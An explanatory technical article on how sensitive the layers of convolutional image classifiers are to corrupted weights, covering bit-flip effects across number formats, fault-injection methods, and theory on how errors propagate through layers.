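# Layer-wise sensitivity of convolutional networks to corrupted parameters

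## How a fault corrupts a weight and how layer sensitivity is measured

A convolutional neural network classifies images by passing them through a series of layers, each of which does arithmetic with numbers set during training, called parameters or weights. A device that runs the network stores the weights in memory as bits, which can change after training if a particle strikes the chip, a memory cell ages, or someone tampers with the hardware. The network keeps running with the altered weight, usually without any error signal. The predictions often stay the same, but occasionally a single changed bit makes nearly all of them wrong.

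Layer sensitivity is how much harm results from damage to a single layer. It matters most where a wrong prediction can hurt someone. Li, Hari and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep Learning Neural Network (DNN) Accelerators and Applications*, give the example of a self-driving car whose network labels an oncoming truck as a bird after a hardware error, so the brakes may not engage.

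Researchers disagree about which layers are most sensitive. Cheney, Schrimpf and Kreiman (2017), in *On the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks*, removed and disturbed weights in AlexNet, an eight-layer image classifier from 2012, and found the first convolutional layer much more fragile than the later ones. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* (2025) reports that random bit flips did more harm in the fully connected layers, which come last, than in the convolutional layers. The two experiments altered the weights in different ways, so their results conflict less than they seem to.

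### From an image to class scores

A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels is a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. A convolutional layer holds a set of filters, which are small blocks of weights. *Image Classification with CNNs*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2025), uses the example of a 5 × 5 × 3 filter, which has 75 weights. The layer places the filter over one corner of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it, sums the 75 products and adds a bias, which is one more learned number. The result is an activation, an intermediate value that the layer passes on. The filter then moves by one pixel and the calculation repeats. A filter 5 wide fits into an image 32 wide at 28 positions, so the output is a 28 × 28 grid of activations called a feature map. Six filters produce six maps, which the next layer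 takes together as its input.

The filter applies the same 75 weights at all 784 positions, so one wrong weight changes every value in its feature map, except where the input it multiplies is zero. In a fully connected layer, each output has its own weight for every input, so a wrong weight enters one multiplication per image and directly changes one output.

Simpler steps run between the convolutions. ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative activation with zero. Pooling shrinks the maps, most often by keeping only the largest value in each small patch. Either step can remove an error. If the correct and corrupted values are both negative, ReLU turns both into zero, and if neither is the largest in its patch, pooling drops both. Masking is the disappearance of an error before it reaches the output.

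Normalisation keeps activations in a steady range. AlexNet scales each value according to the values around it. Most later designs use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature map with a mean and spread recorded during training, then applies a learned scale and shift. These parameters are also stored in memory, so memory faults can corrupt them too.

Very deep networks also have skip connections, which He, Zhang and colleagues (2015) introduced with the ResNet family in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*. A block of two or three layers computes a function F of its input x, and the network passes on F(x) + x. The addition needs no weights unless x and F(x) differ in size. An error made inside the block is added to an intact copy of x, but the skip connection carries any error already in x forward unchanged.

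The ResNet design spreads its weights unevenly across layers. Its first convolutional layer, the stem, has 64 filters of 7 × 7 × 3, or 9,408 weights, and each weight is used at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions per image. At the end, the network averages each remaining feature map down to a single number and passes these numbers to the classifier, a fully connected layer with one output for each of 1,000 classes. In the 18-layer version, the classifier has 512,000 weights. Its outputs are raw class scores, which a final step, softmax, converts into positive numbers that add up to one. The class with the highest number is the network's prediction.

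Layers tend to learn to detect different features during training. First-layer filters often respond to edges at various angles or to opposing colours, and deeper ones to larger structures such as eyes or letters. *CNN Explainer* (2020), an interactive teaching tool, gives car headlights as an example of what a late layer can detect. Everything a late layer computes depends on the output of the early layers.

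### Where faults come from and how long they last

A soft error is a flipped bit in undamaged hardware. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) lists natural causes, including neutrons from cosmic radiation, alpha particles from radioactive isotopes, and electromagnetic leakage on the circuit. Operating conditions can also corrupt bits. *RAPID-DNN* (Debnath, Guha and colleagues, 2026) considers small devices that run at reduced voltage to save power, where voltage fluctuations, missed timing, heat and ageing all raise the chance of a wrong bit.

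Other faults are deliberate. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses the same rows of memory so rapidly that bits flip in neighbouring rows it is not permitted to change. *GPUHammer* (2025) demonstrated the first such attack on an NVIDIA graphics processor, producing up to eight flips across four memory banks. According to SecurityWeek, a single flip cut an image classifier's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%, and NVIDIA confirmed the findings. An attacker with physical access to the device can also cause faults with electromagnetic pulses. Breier, Kučerák and Hou (2026), in *The Weight of a Bit*, fired such pulses at a memory chip that held the weights of four image classifiers. *Characterizing the Fault Response of the Intel Neural Compute Stick 2* (2026) applies single pulses to a commercial accelerator and cautions that fault rates from reprogrammable test chips do not translate directly to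 packaged ones.

How long a fault lasts depends on whether it hits a weight or an activation. A device typically loads the weights into memory once and reuses them for each image, so a flipped weight bit affects every later input until the device reloads the weights from an intact copy. A network that processes 30 camera frames a second would use the wrong weight in 108,000 predictions an hour. A flipped activation bit affects only one prediction, because the next image overwrites the activations.

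Geissler and colleagues accounted for this difference by keeping each of 500 weight faults in place for a full pass over 1,000 test images, while drawing a new activation fault for every image. Reloading does not help when the memory cell itself has failed. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) describes permanent "stuck-at" faults, in which a weight stays fixed at zero or one, as common in memristive hardware, which stores values as electrical resistance.

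### One weight, three flips

The damage from a flip depends heavily on which bit it is and on how the device writes numbers. Take a weight of 0.05.

| Number format | Bit that flips | Stored pattern, before and after | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | Sign | 0 → 1 | −0.05 |
| 32-bit floating point | Top exponent bit | 01111010 → 11111010 | about 1.7 × 10³⁷ |
| 8-bit integer, step 0.001 | Top bit | 00110010 → 10110010 | −0.078 |

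A 32-bit floating-point number has one sign bit, eight exponent bits and 23 fraction bits. The exponent bits form a whole number e, the fraction bits give a factor between 1 and 2, and the value is that factor times 2 to the power e − 127, made positive or negative by the sign bit. For 0.05, the factor is 1.6 and e is 122, because 1.6 × 2⁻⁵ = 0.05. Flipping the sign bit changes the weight by 0.1, which the other terms in the filter's sum may well outweigh. Flipping the top exponent bit adds 128 to e, so the weight becomes 1.6 × 2¹²³ and its product with the input makes the rest of the sum negligible.

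Flipping any other exponent bit changes this weight far less. The three bits below the top one are already 1, so flipping any of them shrinks the weight almost to zero. Flipping one of the remaining four raises it to at most 0.8. Geissler and colleagues found the same pattern in whole networks. Trained weights cluster around zero, and in the networks they examined, the top exponent bit is always 0 and the next three are nearly always 1. In the 50-layer network ResNet-50, 99.8% of the wrong predictions caused by single weight faults came from the top exponent bit. They saw none from the fraction bits.

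The danger of flipping even this bit depends on the weight's value. The flip turns a weight of 2.0 into exactly 0, and a weight of 1.5 into a "not a number" code that the program can detect. To account for this, *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) groups the values in a layer into ranges that react similarly to a given flip, and runs more tests on the ranges that are both common and hard to predict.

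Bit flips are much less damaging when weights are stored as eight-bit integers. The device stores a whole number between −128 and 127 and multiplies it by a stored step size to recover the weight. With a step of 0.001, the weight 0.05 is stored as 50. The top bit counts for −128, so setting it gives 50 − 128 = −78 and a weight of −0.078. That is a large error for this weight, but with this step no flip can move a weight outside the range −0.128 to 0.127. Breier and colleagues observed the difference between the formats on real memory. After one pulse, their floating-point networks lost almost all accuracy, while an 8-bit version of VGG-11, a network with many weights, still classified around 70% of images correctly.

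### The measuring procedure

Researchers measure sensitivity by fault injection, which means introducing faults on purpose and observing the result. Before starting they state a fault model: which bits may fail, how many, and for how long. Debnath and colleagues set out the layer-by-layer version as an explicit algorithm, and most studies follow some form of it:

1. Run the test images through the undamaged network and record its accuracy and its prediction for each image.
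2. Corrupt weights at random in one layer, leaving every other layer intact.
3. Run the same images again and count the changed predictions or the lost accuracy.
4. Restore the layer, draw new fault locations and repeat, then average over the trials.
5. Do the same for each remaining layer and rank the layers by their averages.

If A₀ is the fault-free accuracy and Aₖ(l) is the accuracy in trial k with faults only in layer l, the sensitivity of that layer over N trials is its mean accuracy loss:

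S(l) = (1/N) × Σₖ [A₀ − Aₖ(l)]

*SANAI* (2026), a method for protecting weights against bit flips, scores layers with essentially the same formula.

The other common measure is the probability of silent data corruption (SDC), a wrong output produced without any error signal. Li, Hari and colleagues count an SDC whenever the top prediction differs from the fault-free network's prediction for the same image, whether or not that prediction was correct. Geissler and colleagues count only images that the network classified correctly before the fault and incorrectly after it.

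The definitions can give different numbers for the same fault. Suppose a network classifies 800 of 1,000 test images correctly. After a fault, 60 of those become wrong, 10 previously wrong images become right, and 30 wrong ones change to a different wrong class. Accuracy drops from 80% to 75%, a loss of 5 points. The SDC probability is 100 in 1,000, or 10%, by Li and colleagues' definition, and 60 in 800, or 7.5%, by Geissler and colleagues' definition. Accuracy loss is the lowest figure partly because the 10 newly correct images offset some of the 60 new errors. These differences can distort comparisons of percentages across studies, but they don't affect comparisons of layers within one study.

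Some faults cause errors that a system can detect. A huge weight can push a sum past the largest number the format can hold, which produces an infinity, and later operations may turn infinities into "not a number" values. Geissler and colleagues count these runs separately as detected errors, reasoning that a real system could notice them and switch to a fallback. A study that counts them as wrong predictions will report more harm from the same bit flips.

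Measuring a layer's sensitivity with single bit flips takes many trials. Most of the harm in 32-bit weights comes from one bit in 32, so five random flips will all miss that bit about 85% of the time, and the layer will look insensitive. Cheney and colleagues could use just three to five runs per setting because each run disturbed many weights at once. Testing every possible flip is rarely practical. AlexNet, for example, has about 61 million parameters, or almost two billion bits, and each flip would need its own pass over the test images.

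Injecting only a sample of the possible faults makes the measurement manageable. For ResNet8, a very small network, Bires and colleagues estimated the failure rates caused by weight flips with 79,426 injections in an hour and a half, compared with 753,050 injections and more than 14 hours for an established sampling method. Both methods had a target error margin of one percentage point at 99% confidence, and their estimates agreed closely.

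Damaging one layer at a time also misses how faults in different layers combine. Radiation and low voltage can corrupt several layers at once, and the combined harm may not equal the sum of the separate harms. Debnath and colleagues therefore use the single-layer scores only to pick out the two or three most sensitive layers, and run their final tests on the whole network.

### Three ways of dosing a layer

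Step 2 of the procedure hides a choice. To compare a small layer with a large one, a researcher has to decide what counts as the same amount of damage. AlexNet makes the difficulty plain, because Cheney and colleagues published the size and spread of each of its layers. The first convolutional layer has 34,848 weights with a standard deviation of 0.0559. The first fully connected layer has 37,748,736 weights, over a thousand times as many, with a standard deviation of 0.00229. Equal treatment of these two layers can mean any of the following, assuming 32-bit weights:

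| Dose | First convolutional layer | First fully connected layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of faults: 100 flips | 1 flip per 348 weights | 1 flip per 377,487 weights |
| Same bit error rate: one in a million | about 1.1 flips | about 1,208 flips |
| Same relative disturbance: noise equal to the layer's own spread | noise of 0.0559 on every weight | noise of 0.00229 on every weight |

Injecting the same number of faults into each layer, often just one, measures how likely the prediction is to change if a bit in that layer flips. Bires and colleagues use this method. The layer's size doesn't directly affect the score, so the score doesn't measure how often faults will occur there.

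The bit error rate is the probability that a stored bit flips. At a fixed rate, large layers receive more flips because they have more bits. A layer's exposure is the number of bits it keeps in memory. When flips are rare, the expected harm is roughly the exposure times the bit error rate times the harm from a single flip. A fixed rate is suitable for finding which layer's faults will reduce accuracy the most when the whole memory degrades evenly. *SANAI* and *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* both apply a flip probability to every bit.

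Debnath and colleagues define the dose similarly. They select stored values with a fixed probability and flip exactly one bit in each selected value. Their values are 16 bits long, so a probability of one in a thousand per value amounts to one in 16,000 per bit. Per-value and per-bit rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

The flip rate also needs to be chosen carefully. At one flip per million bits, the first layer of AlexNet has no flips in about a third of trials. At very high rates, accuracy stops falling. *An ECC-based Fault Tolerance Approach for DNNs* found almost the same accuracy at flip probabilities of 0.01 and 0.1, because at both the network was already doing no better than random guessing. The paper calls this saturation. An experiment cannot rank layers that have all reached this floor.

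Layer sensitivity can be measured without modeling a hardware fault by adding noise scaled to the layer's own weights. Cheney and colleagues added random noise to every weight in a layer and set its standard deviation as a multiple of the standard deviation of that layer's weights. They scaled the noise because the spread of weights differs between layers by up to two orders of magnitude. Noise of 0.0559, which is mild for the first convolutional layer of AlexNet, would be 24 times the typical size of a weight in the first fully connected layer and would overwhelm that layer's learned values. Scaled noise tests how accurately a layer's weights must keep their values for the network to keep working. A real bit flip is not scaled to the layer, since flipping the top exponent bit multiplies a small weight by the same enormous factor in any layer.

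The three doses measure the harm per fault, the harm per unit of memory decay, and the precision a layer needs. The experiments with random bit flips show that a layer can rank high on one measure and low on another.

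## What theory predicts about faults in early layers

An error from a corrupted weight in the first layer has to pass through every later layer before it can change a prediction. Early layers are usually expected to be fragile because this gives their errors more layers in which to grow, but the errors can also shrink along the way. Whether they grow or shrink depends on how strongly the later layers amplify their inputs.

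### How an error reaches the output

If a fault changes a layer's weights by ΔW, the sums the layer computes from its input activations h change by ΔW × h. For a single faulty weight, this is the change in the weight times the one activation it multiplies. For example, if a weight of 0.05 flips sign while its input is 2, the weight changes by −0.1, so one sum is 0.2 too low.

If ReLU lets the error through, the next layer multiplies it by its own weights, and so does every layer after that. A layer's gain is the factor by which it lengthens or shortens an error, where the length is the square root of the summed squares. For a fault in layer l of a network with L layers:

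error in the class scores ≈ (length of ΔW × h) × gain(l+1) × gain(l+2) × … × gain(L)

Bernstein, Vahdat and colleagues (2020) write the same chain as a product of matrices, one for each later layer, in *On the distance between two neural networks and the stability of learning*. The formula is a first-order estimate that assumes the error is too small to switch any ReLU on or off. When that holds, the estimate is exact, because a ReLU network is linear between switches.

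With seven later layers and a gain of 1.5 in each, the error grows by a factor of 1.5⁷, or about 17. With a gain of 0.8, it shrinks to about 0.21 of its original size. The error of 0.2 from the flipped sign would reach the output as 3.4 in the first network and 0.04 in the second. The error therefore grows with remaining depth only if the typical gain exceeds one. If the gain is below one, the early layers are the safest place for a fault. Whether the error changes the prediction depends on the margin, the lead of the top class score over the runner-up. With a margin of 1, the prediction cannot change if every score moves by less than 0.5.

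*From Arithmetic to Logic* (Bacellar, Chemudupati et al., 2026) extends this to bit flips in every layer at once. In its model, each layer multiplies the squared error it receives by the squared gain and adds a fixed amount of new error from its own flipped bits. The total error levels off with depth when the gain is below one, grows in proportion to depth when the gain is one, and grows exponentially when the gain is above one. In an eight-layer network with a gain of 1.5, the model predicts that the first layer causes 56% of the final squared error and the last layer 0.2%. With a gain of 0.8, the first layer causes under 2% and the last 37%.

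Bacellar and colleagues also flipped bits in fully connected networks of one to six layers and found the deeper ones less robust, which they attribute to later layers amplifying early errors. This is plausible, but deeper networks also have more weights to corrupt, and the group's own model predicts more error with depth even without amplification. Because the experiment corrupted the whole network, it can't distinguish between these explanations.

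### The trajectory-length theorem

Raghu, Poole and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the Expressive Power of Deep Neural Networks* that the gain usually exceeds one. They measured how much a network stretches a curve of inputs that leads from one image to another. As the input moves along this curve, the activations in each layer trace a curve of their own, whose length is called the trajectory length.

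Their theorem concerns networks with random weights, as they are before training. Every layer has k units, and the weights come from a normal distribution with variance σ²/k. For ReLU networks, the theorem as published puts the expected length after d layers at no less than the order of

(σ × √k / √(k+1))ᵈ × length of the input curve

In a wide network the fraction √k / √(k+1) is almost one, so each layer contributes a factor of about σ. If σ exceeds one, the curve lengthens exponentially with depth. The proof calculates how far apart two neighbouring points on the curve are after one more layer. It uses only the part of their difference that is perpendicular to the layer's activations, because the random weights act on that part independently of the rest. Applying the one-layer result d times gives the formula.

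Raghu and colleagues then point out that the argument applies to any layer, not only to the input. An error in any layer is also a small difference between two sets of activations, so it too should grow exponentially with the number of layers that follow. Damage to an early weight should therefore do more harm than the same damage to a late one, and they report a noise experiment on a trained convolutional network that fits this prediction.

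The theorem supports less than this, partly because the published formula for ReLU networks contains an error. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021) found in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length* that the last step of the proof drops a factor of 2, and Raghu's group confirmed the error. The correct factor per layer is about σ/2. At the standard setting for ReLU networks, where σ is √2, the published formula gives growth by a factor of at least 1.41 per layer, or about 11 over seven layers. The corrected factor is 0.71 per layer, which guarantees only that the curve keeps at least 9% of its length over seven layers and so is not evidence of growth.

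Hanin and colleagues also proved that the expected length at that setting stays almost constant, falling slightly by a factor of about exp(−⅝ × the sum of 1/width over the hidden layers). For seven hidden layers of 100 units, with equally large input and output, that is a loss of about 4%. In the worst case the length would still grow exponentially, but this requires the direction that one layer stretches most to line up with the direction that the next layer stretches most, which almost never happens with independent random layers. Multiplying all weights and biases by c multiplies the length by c to the power of the depth. Large weights can therefore easily produce exponential growth, which reflects the size of the weights rather than the depth of the network.

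Training changes the weights, so the random case is only a starting point. Raghu and colleagues trained a convolutional network from the standard initialization on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Trajectories did not grow exponentially at first, but the weights became larger during training, and by the end trajectories did grow exponentially, except at the pooling layers and the last fully connected layer. *Survey of Expressivity in Deep Neural Networks* (Raghu, Poole and colleagues, 2016), an earlier summary of the work, reports that training shortened trajectories in a network that began with very large weights and lengthened them in one that began with smaller weights. A trained network's gain therefore has to be measured and cannot be inferred from its depth.

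A working classifier has to separate images of different classes, so a path from one image to another should lengthen as it passes through the layers. An error need not follow such a path, so it may not grow in the same way. In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) added random noise to the input of individual layers in a trained VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise was initially 10% of the length of the layer's input, and its size relative to the correct activations fell rapidly in the layers that followed.

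Their explanation is that a trained layer strongly amplifies a few directions, and the correct activations lie mostly along those directions, while random noise spreads over all directions. Suppose a layer doubles one direction and halves 99 others. Activations along the strong direction double in length. Noise spread evenly over all 100 directions shrinks to about 0.54 of its length, so relative to the activations it falls to about 0.27 in one layer. The error from a faulty weight may shrink less, because a wrong filter weight adds a shifted copy of one input map to one output map, which resembles a real feature more than it resembles random noise.

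The effect of batch normalisation depends on the stage of training. Raghu and colleagues found that after a few hundred training steps, batch-normalisation layers shortened trajectories and so reduced the growth. At the very start of training, they can do the reverse. *A Mean Field Theory of Batch Normalization* (2019) proves that in wide, fully connected networks with random weights and no skip connections, batch normalisation makes gradients grow exponentially with depth. A gradient measures how strongly the output responds to a weight and contains the same product of later gains, so early weights in these networks would be extremely sensitive. The paper also reports that the spread of gradients across layers becomes much smaller after a single training step.

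At inference, batch normalisation uses a fixed mean and variance recorded during training, so it cannot correct for a fault that makes a feature map ten times too large. It multiplies the error by a fixed factor, which may be above or below one.

### Why depth alone favours no layer

In the error formula, the error from a fault in an earlier layer passes through more gains afterwards, but the fault multiplies activations that have passed through fewer gains. The argument from remaining depth accounts for only the first of these effects.

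Suppose a network is a chain of eight layers with one weight each, all equal to 1.5, and no ReLU. An input of 1 produces an output of 1.5⁸, or about 25.6. If the first weight is raised by 10%, its output is too large by 0.15, and the other seven weights multiply this error by 17.1, so the final error is about 2.56. If the last weight is raised by 10% instead, its input is already 17.1, so the final error is again 0.15 × 17.1, or about 2.56. A 10% increase in any one of the eight weights changes the output by the same amount, whether the value they share is above or below one.

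With full weight matrices the equality becomes an equal limit. The spectral norm of a matrix, written ‖W‖, is the largest factor by which it can lengthen any input. In a linear network, a change ΔW in layer l can alter the output by at most

|x| × ‖W₁‖ × ‖W₂‖ × … × ‖W_L‖ × (‖ΔW‖ / ‖W_l‖)

where |x| is the length of the input. The product of norms is the same whichever layer is damaged. Only the relative change in the last bracket refers to a particular layer, so a 1% change has the same worst case everywhere.

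Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved a version for ReLU networks. They wanted to explain why large networks do well on images they have not seen, and for that they needed to know how far the output moves when the weights do. Let d be the number of layers and B the greatest length of an input, and let every layer i change by some Uᵢ whose norm is at most 1/d of the layer's own. Then the output moves by at most

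e × B × ‖W₁‖ × … × ‖W_d‖ × (‖U₁‖/‖W₁‖ + … + ‖U_d‖/‖W_d‖)

where e is 2.718. The proof goes forward one layer at a time. The error after a layer is at most the error before it, stretched by the damaged layer, plus the new error that the layer's own damage makes from its correct input. ReLU never lengthens an error. Damage can raise each layer's norm by a factor of at most 1 + 1/d, and d such factors multiply to less than e. Every layer enters the final sum in the same way, whether it comes first or last. *Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (2026) still treats this kind of bound as essential and lists extensions to graph networks and to deliberately manipulated inputs.

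The proof also uses the fact that doubling all the weights in one layer of a ReLU network and halving those in the next leaves the network's function unchanged, biases aside. Noise of a fixed size then does less harm in the doubled layer and more in the halved one. An experimenter who adds the same absolute noise to each layer can therefore make almost any layer look fragile by rescaling the network first. Noise scaled to the layer's weights, which Cheney and colleagues used, avoids this problem, as do sign flips, which change each weight by twice its size.

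The lemma covers only modest damage. In an eight-layer network, it allows each layer to change by up to an eighth of its norm, and flipping the top exponent bit causes a far larger change. Bernstein and colleagues derived a bound without this restriction for activation functions that always pass on some fraction of their input. Their bound multiplies the relative changes instead of adding them, but it also treats all layers alike. With a 10% change in each layer, the product is 1.1² = 1.21 for two layers and 1.1¹⁶ = 4.6 for sixteen. In their experiments, a 16-layer network broke down much faster than a 2-layer one when they disturbed all layers together. Under this kind of damage, depth makes the whole network more fragile but does not make early layers more sensitive than late ones.

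These are upper limits, and two layers with the same limit can still differ greatly in practice. But given the symmetry, if the first layer is more fragile than the others at the same relative damage, something other than remaining depth has to explain it.

### Layer size, weight reuse and dependence

Layer size could affect sensitivity to faults, because a single weight is a larger part of a small layer. If a layer has n weights of typical size s, its weight vector has length s × √n. Flipping the sign of one typical weight changes the vector by 2s, a relative change of 2/√n. This is 1.1% for the 34,848 weights in AlexNet's first convolutional layer and 0.03% for the 37.7 million weights in its first fully connected layer.

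Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow*, proved a more exact relation while studying pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller. They multiplied each weight by its gradient, which can be the gradient of any single number computed from the output, such as the winning class's score. The product estimates how much that number would fall if the weight became zero, and a sign flip would lower it by about twice as much. In a ReLU network without biases, these products add up to the same total in every layer because, as in the rescaling trick, increasing all the weights in a layer by 1% has the same effect on the output whichever layer it is. The average product per weight is therefore inversely proportional to the number of weights in the layer. By this rule, the average in AlexNet's first layer is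 1,083 times the average in its first fully connected layer.

The factor is only a rough guide to the harm from a fault. The law fixes the sum of the scores, which can be positive or negative, but the harm depends on their size, regardless of sign. However, Tanaka and colleagues found the same inverse relation for a pruning score that ignores signs, in a VGG-19 with random weights. Biases add terms to the totals. *Input-Layer Starvation* (2026), a study of pruning in network-security software, also cautions that the argument changes when normalisation layers are present.

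The law also predicts that the ranking of layers depends on whether each layer receives the same number of faults or the same bit error rate. With one fault per layer, small layers should appear most sensitive, and the first layer is among the smallest in most convolutional networks. At a fixed bit error rate, a layer with a thousand times as many weights receives a thousand times as many flips, but each flip has about a thousandth of the effect. These differences cancel on average, so the first layer's disadvantage should largely disappear.

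Convolutional layers also reuse their weights. In ResNet-50, a stem weight acts at 12,544 positions per image. The last stage's feature maps are 7 by 7, so a weight there acts at 49 positions, while a classifier weight acts once. The table lists these counts alongside the effect of layer size, assuming a typical weight whose sign flips.

| Layer in ResNet-50 | Weights in layer | Weights per output channel or class | Uses of a weight per image | Change to its filter or class weights | Change to whole layer |
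|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stem, 7 × 7 | 9,408 | 147 | 12,544 | 16% | 2.1% |
| A 3 × 3 layer in the last stage | 2,359,296 | 4,608 | 49 | 3% | 0.13% |
| Classifier | 2,048,000 | 2,048 | 1 | 4% | 0.14% |

Reuse matters less than the ratio of 12,544 positions to 49 suggests. The wrong weight adds an error at every position, but every position also holds correct signal, so the relative error in the feature map doesn't rise with the number of positions. Reuse does make the error more likely to survive somewhere in the map. Suppose ReLU or pooling has a 99% chance of removing the error at any one position, independently of the others. The chance that it removes the error everywhere is 61% with 49 positions and practically zero with 12,544. Real positions are not independent, since neighbouring patches of an image look alike, but having more of them still makes the error more likely to survive.

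Averaging over positions doesn't reduce the error much either. After a ReLU, all activations are zero or positive, so a weight that is too large makes every affected sum too large, and the errors at different positions add up instead of cancelling. ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps over all 49 positions, which would reduce independent errors by a factor of seven but does not reduce errors that all have the same sign.

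The remaining candidate explanation is that later layers depend on the early ones. In ResNet-50, all information about an image passes through the 64 filters of the stem. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) uses the Sobel filter, a standard filter for detecting horizontal edges, to illustrate how flipping the sign of one weight can affect such a filter. Its top row is 1, 2, 1, its middle row is zero, and its bottom row is −1, −2, −1. The weights sum to zero, so an evenly grey area gives no response and a horizontal edge gives a strong one. If the −2 becomes +2, the weights sum to 4. An even area with a brightness of 0.5 then produces a response of 2, and the filter reacts to brightness almost everywhere instead of to edges.

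A second fault in the same filter can undo part of the damage. If the +2 in the top row also flips, the weights sum to zero again and the response to even areas returns to zero. Galil and colleagues show mathematically that two sign flips partly cancel when the weights have opposite signs and the pixels under them tend to be bright or dark together. The first condition is common in edge filters and the second in natural images. So two faults in one early filter may do less harm than two faults in different filters.

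The damage from losing a filter depends on whether other filters supply the same information, which none of the theorems takes into account. A network with several similar edge detectors could lose one with little effect. Unlike layer size and weight reuse, this redundancy can't be determined from the topology alone, because it depends on what the network has learned.

### Masking, skip connections and the classifier

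Several effects can make faults in early layers less harmful. The most general is masking, in which an error disappears before it reaches the output. An error in the stem passes through dozens of ReLU steps on the way, whereas an error in the classifier passes through none. Theory shows which kinds of error ReLU can stop, but only measurement can show how often hardware errors are masked.

Bacellar and colleagues analyzed how errors of any size pass through ReLU. If the correct sum is positive, a positive error passes through in full, while a negative error can lower the output only to zero. Max pooling also limits negative errors but not positive ones. They also note that a faulty weight has no effect when its input is zero, so layers whose inputs are mostly zero are less affected.

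When the top exponent bit of a weight flips in a layer whose inputs come from a ReLU, the effect depends on the weight's sign. A weight of 0.05 becomes about 1.7 × 10³⁷ and fills its feature map with enormous positive values. A weight of −0.05 becomes equally large and negative, so the ReLU that follows turns the affected sums into zeros, and the network merely loses most of one map. (A batch-normalisation layer with a negative learned scale would swap the two cases.) The stem lacks this protection because image pipelines commonly subtract the average pixel value, which gives the stem inputs of both signs. A huge weight of either sign therefore produces huge positive values somewhere in the image.

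Gains hardly matter for errors near 10³⁷, because such an error still ruins the prediction after shrinking to 0.21 of its value over seven layers. The argument from remaining depth therefore applies to moderate errors, such as sign flips, flips in eight-bit integers and added noise. If anything, a high gain could make some early exponent faults easier to notice. With a gain of 1.5 per layer, an error of 1.7 × 10³⁷ exceeds the largest 32-bit floating-point number, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, after eight layers and becomes an infinity, which a system can detect.

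Skip connections limit the harm from a fault inside a block, but they carry forward any error already in its input x. Suppose each block's own function F has a gain of 0.1. Without skip connections, 16 such blocks would reduce an error to 10⁻¹⁶ of its size. With them, each block multiplies the error by between 0.9 and 1.1, so between 18% and 460% of it remains after 16 blocks. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, and its stem comes before all of them, so no skip connection carries a clean copy of the image past a damaged stem.

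The classifier has no bypass either, and its errors go straight into the class scores. Each of its weights affects only one class's score, so the damage depends on the sign of the error. If a top exponent flip makes a classifier weight hugely positive, the network predicts that weight's class for nearly every image, and accuracy on a balanced 1,000-class test falls to about 0.1%. If the weight becomes hugely negative, the network never predicts that class, and accuracy falls by at most 0.1 percentage points. A stem fault has no similarly harmless case, because its error can spread to every feature and so to every score. The classifier looks safer still when errors are moderate. A sign flip changes one score by twice the weight times its input, and the prediction changes only if that exceeds the margin.

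### The cost of a sign flip

The first-order formula predicts how far the scores move. A related estimate predicts how much the network's loss, the quantity that training minimises, will increase. Galil and colleagues take this estimate from the pruning literature, where researchers have long used it to find unnecessary weights.

For a small change Δ in one weight w, the loss changes by about

gradient × Δ + ½ × curvature × Δ²

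The curvature is the rate at which the gradient itself changes as the weight moves, so it measures how steeply the loss rises on either side of a minimum. Training ends near a minimum, where the gradient is close to zero and the first term disappears. A sign flip turns w into −w, so Δ is −2w and Δ² is 4w². The cost of the flip is therefore about

2 × w² × curvature

Among weights with equal curvature, flipping the sign of a larger one does more damage. Flipping a weight of 0.5 increases the loss a hundred times as much as flipping one of 0.05. Galil and colleagues consider roughly equal curvature a fair assumption within a layer, especially in early convolutional layers. Under that assumption, an attacker can find the worst sign bits in a layer just by looking for its largest weights.

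The assumption of equal curvature is much weaker for weights in different layers. The typical weight in AlexNet's first convolutional layer is 24 times as large as in its first fully connected layer, so with equal curvature, flipping its sign would raise the loss about 600 times as much. But doubling the weights and biases of one ReLU layer and halving the weights of the next changes neither the network's behaviour nor the effect of any sign flip. In the doubled layer w² rises fourfold, so the curvature must fall to a quarter. A fair comparison between layers therefore has to use the product of w² and curvature. Galil and colleagues found that weight size alone doesn't always identify the most damaging sign flips. The largest weights are in the early layers in most of the networks they examined, but in later layers in ShuffleNetV2, a compact design for mobile devices. In that network, flipping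 sign bits chosen by weight size alone did much less damage than flipping sign bits chosen from the early layers.

Curvature also links this estimate to the error formula. A common approximation takes the curvature of a weight to be the square of the output's response to that weight, times a factor that depends only on the loss at the output. The response is the weight's input times the later gains, summed over all positions where the filter acts. The increase in loss from a sign flip is then roughly proportional to the square of the error it causes in the class scores. Early weights have high curvature if the later gains are large or if the errors they cause add up over many positions, and low curvature if later layers suppress those errors.

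Galil and colleagues also mention a firmer guarantee. If the loss curves upward by at least μ in every direction, flipping the signs of a set of weights raises the loss by at least 2μ times the sum of their squares. A plain ReLU network cannot meet this condition for any positive μ, because the rescaling of adjacent layers doesn't change the loss. They claim less about layer position. They observe that an early error can grow by at most the product of the later layers' maximum gains, but they offer this only as motivation for attacking early layers and rely mainly on experiments.

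Since the estimate assumes a small change, it is least reliable for the large weights it singles out, and it fails entirely when the top exponent bit flips. Such a flip turns 0.05 into 1.7 × 10³⁷. With a curvature of 1, the predicted loss would be about 10⁷⁴, which is unrelated to how many images the network then misclassifies.

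## Experiments that add noise to, cut or reset whole layers

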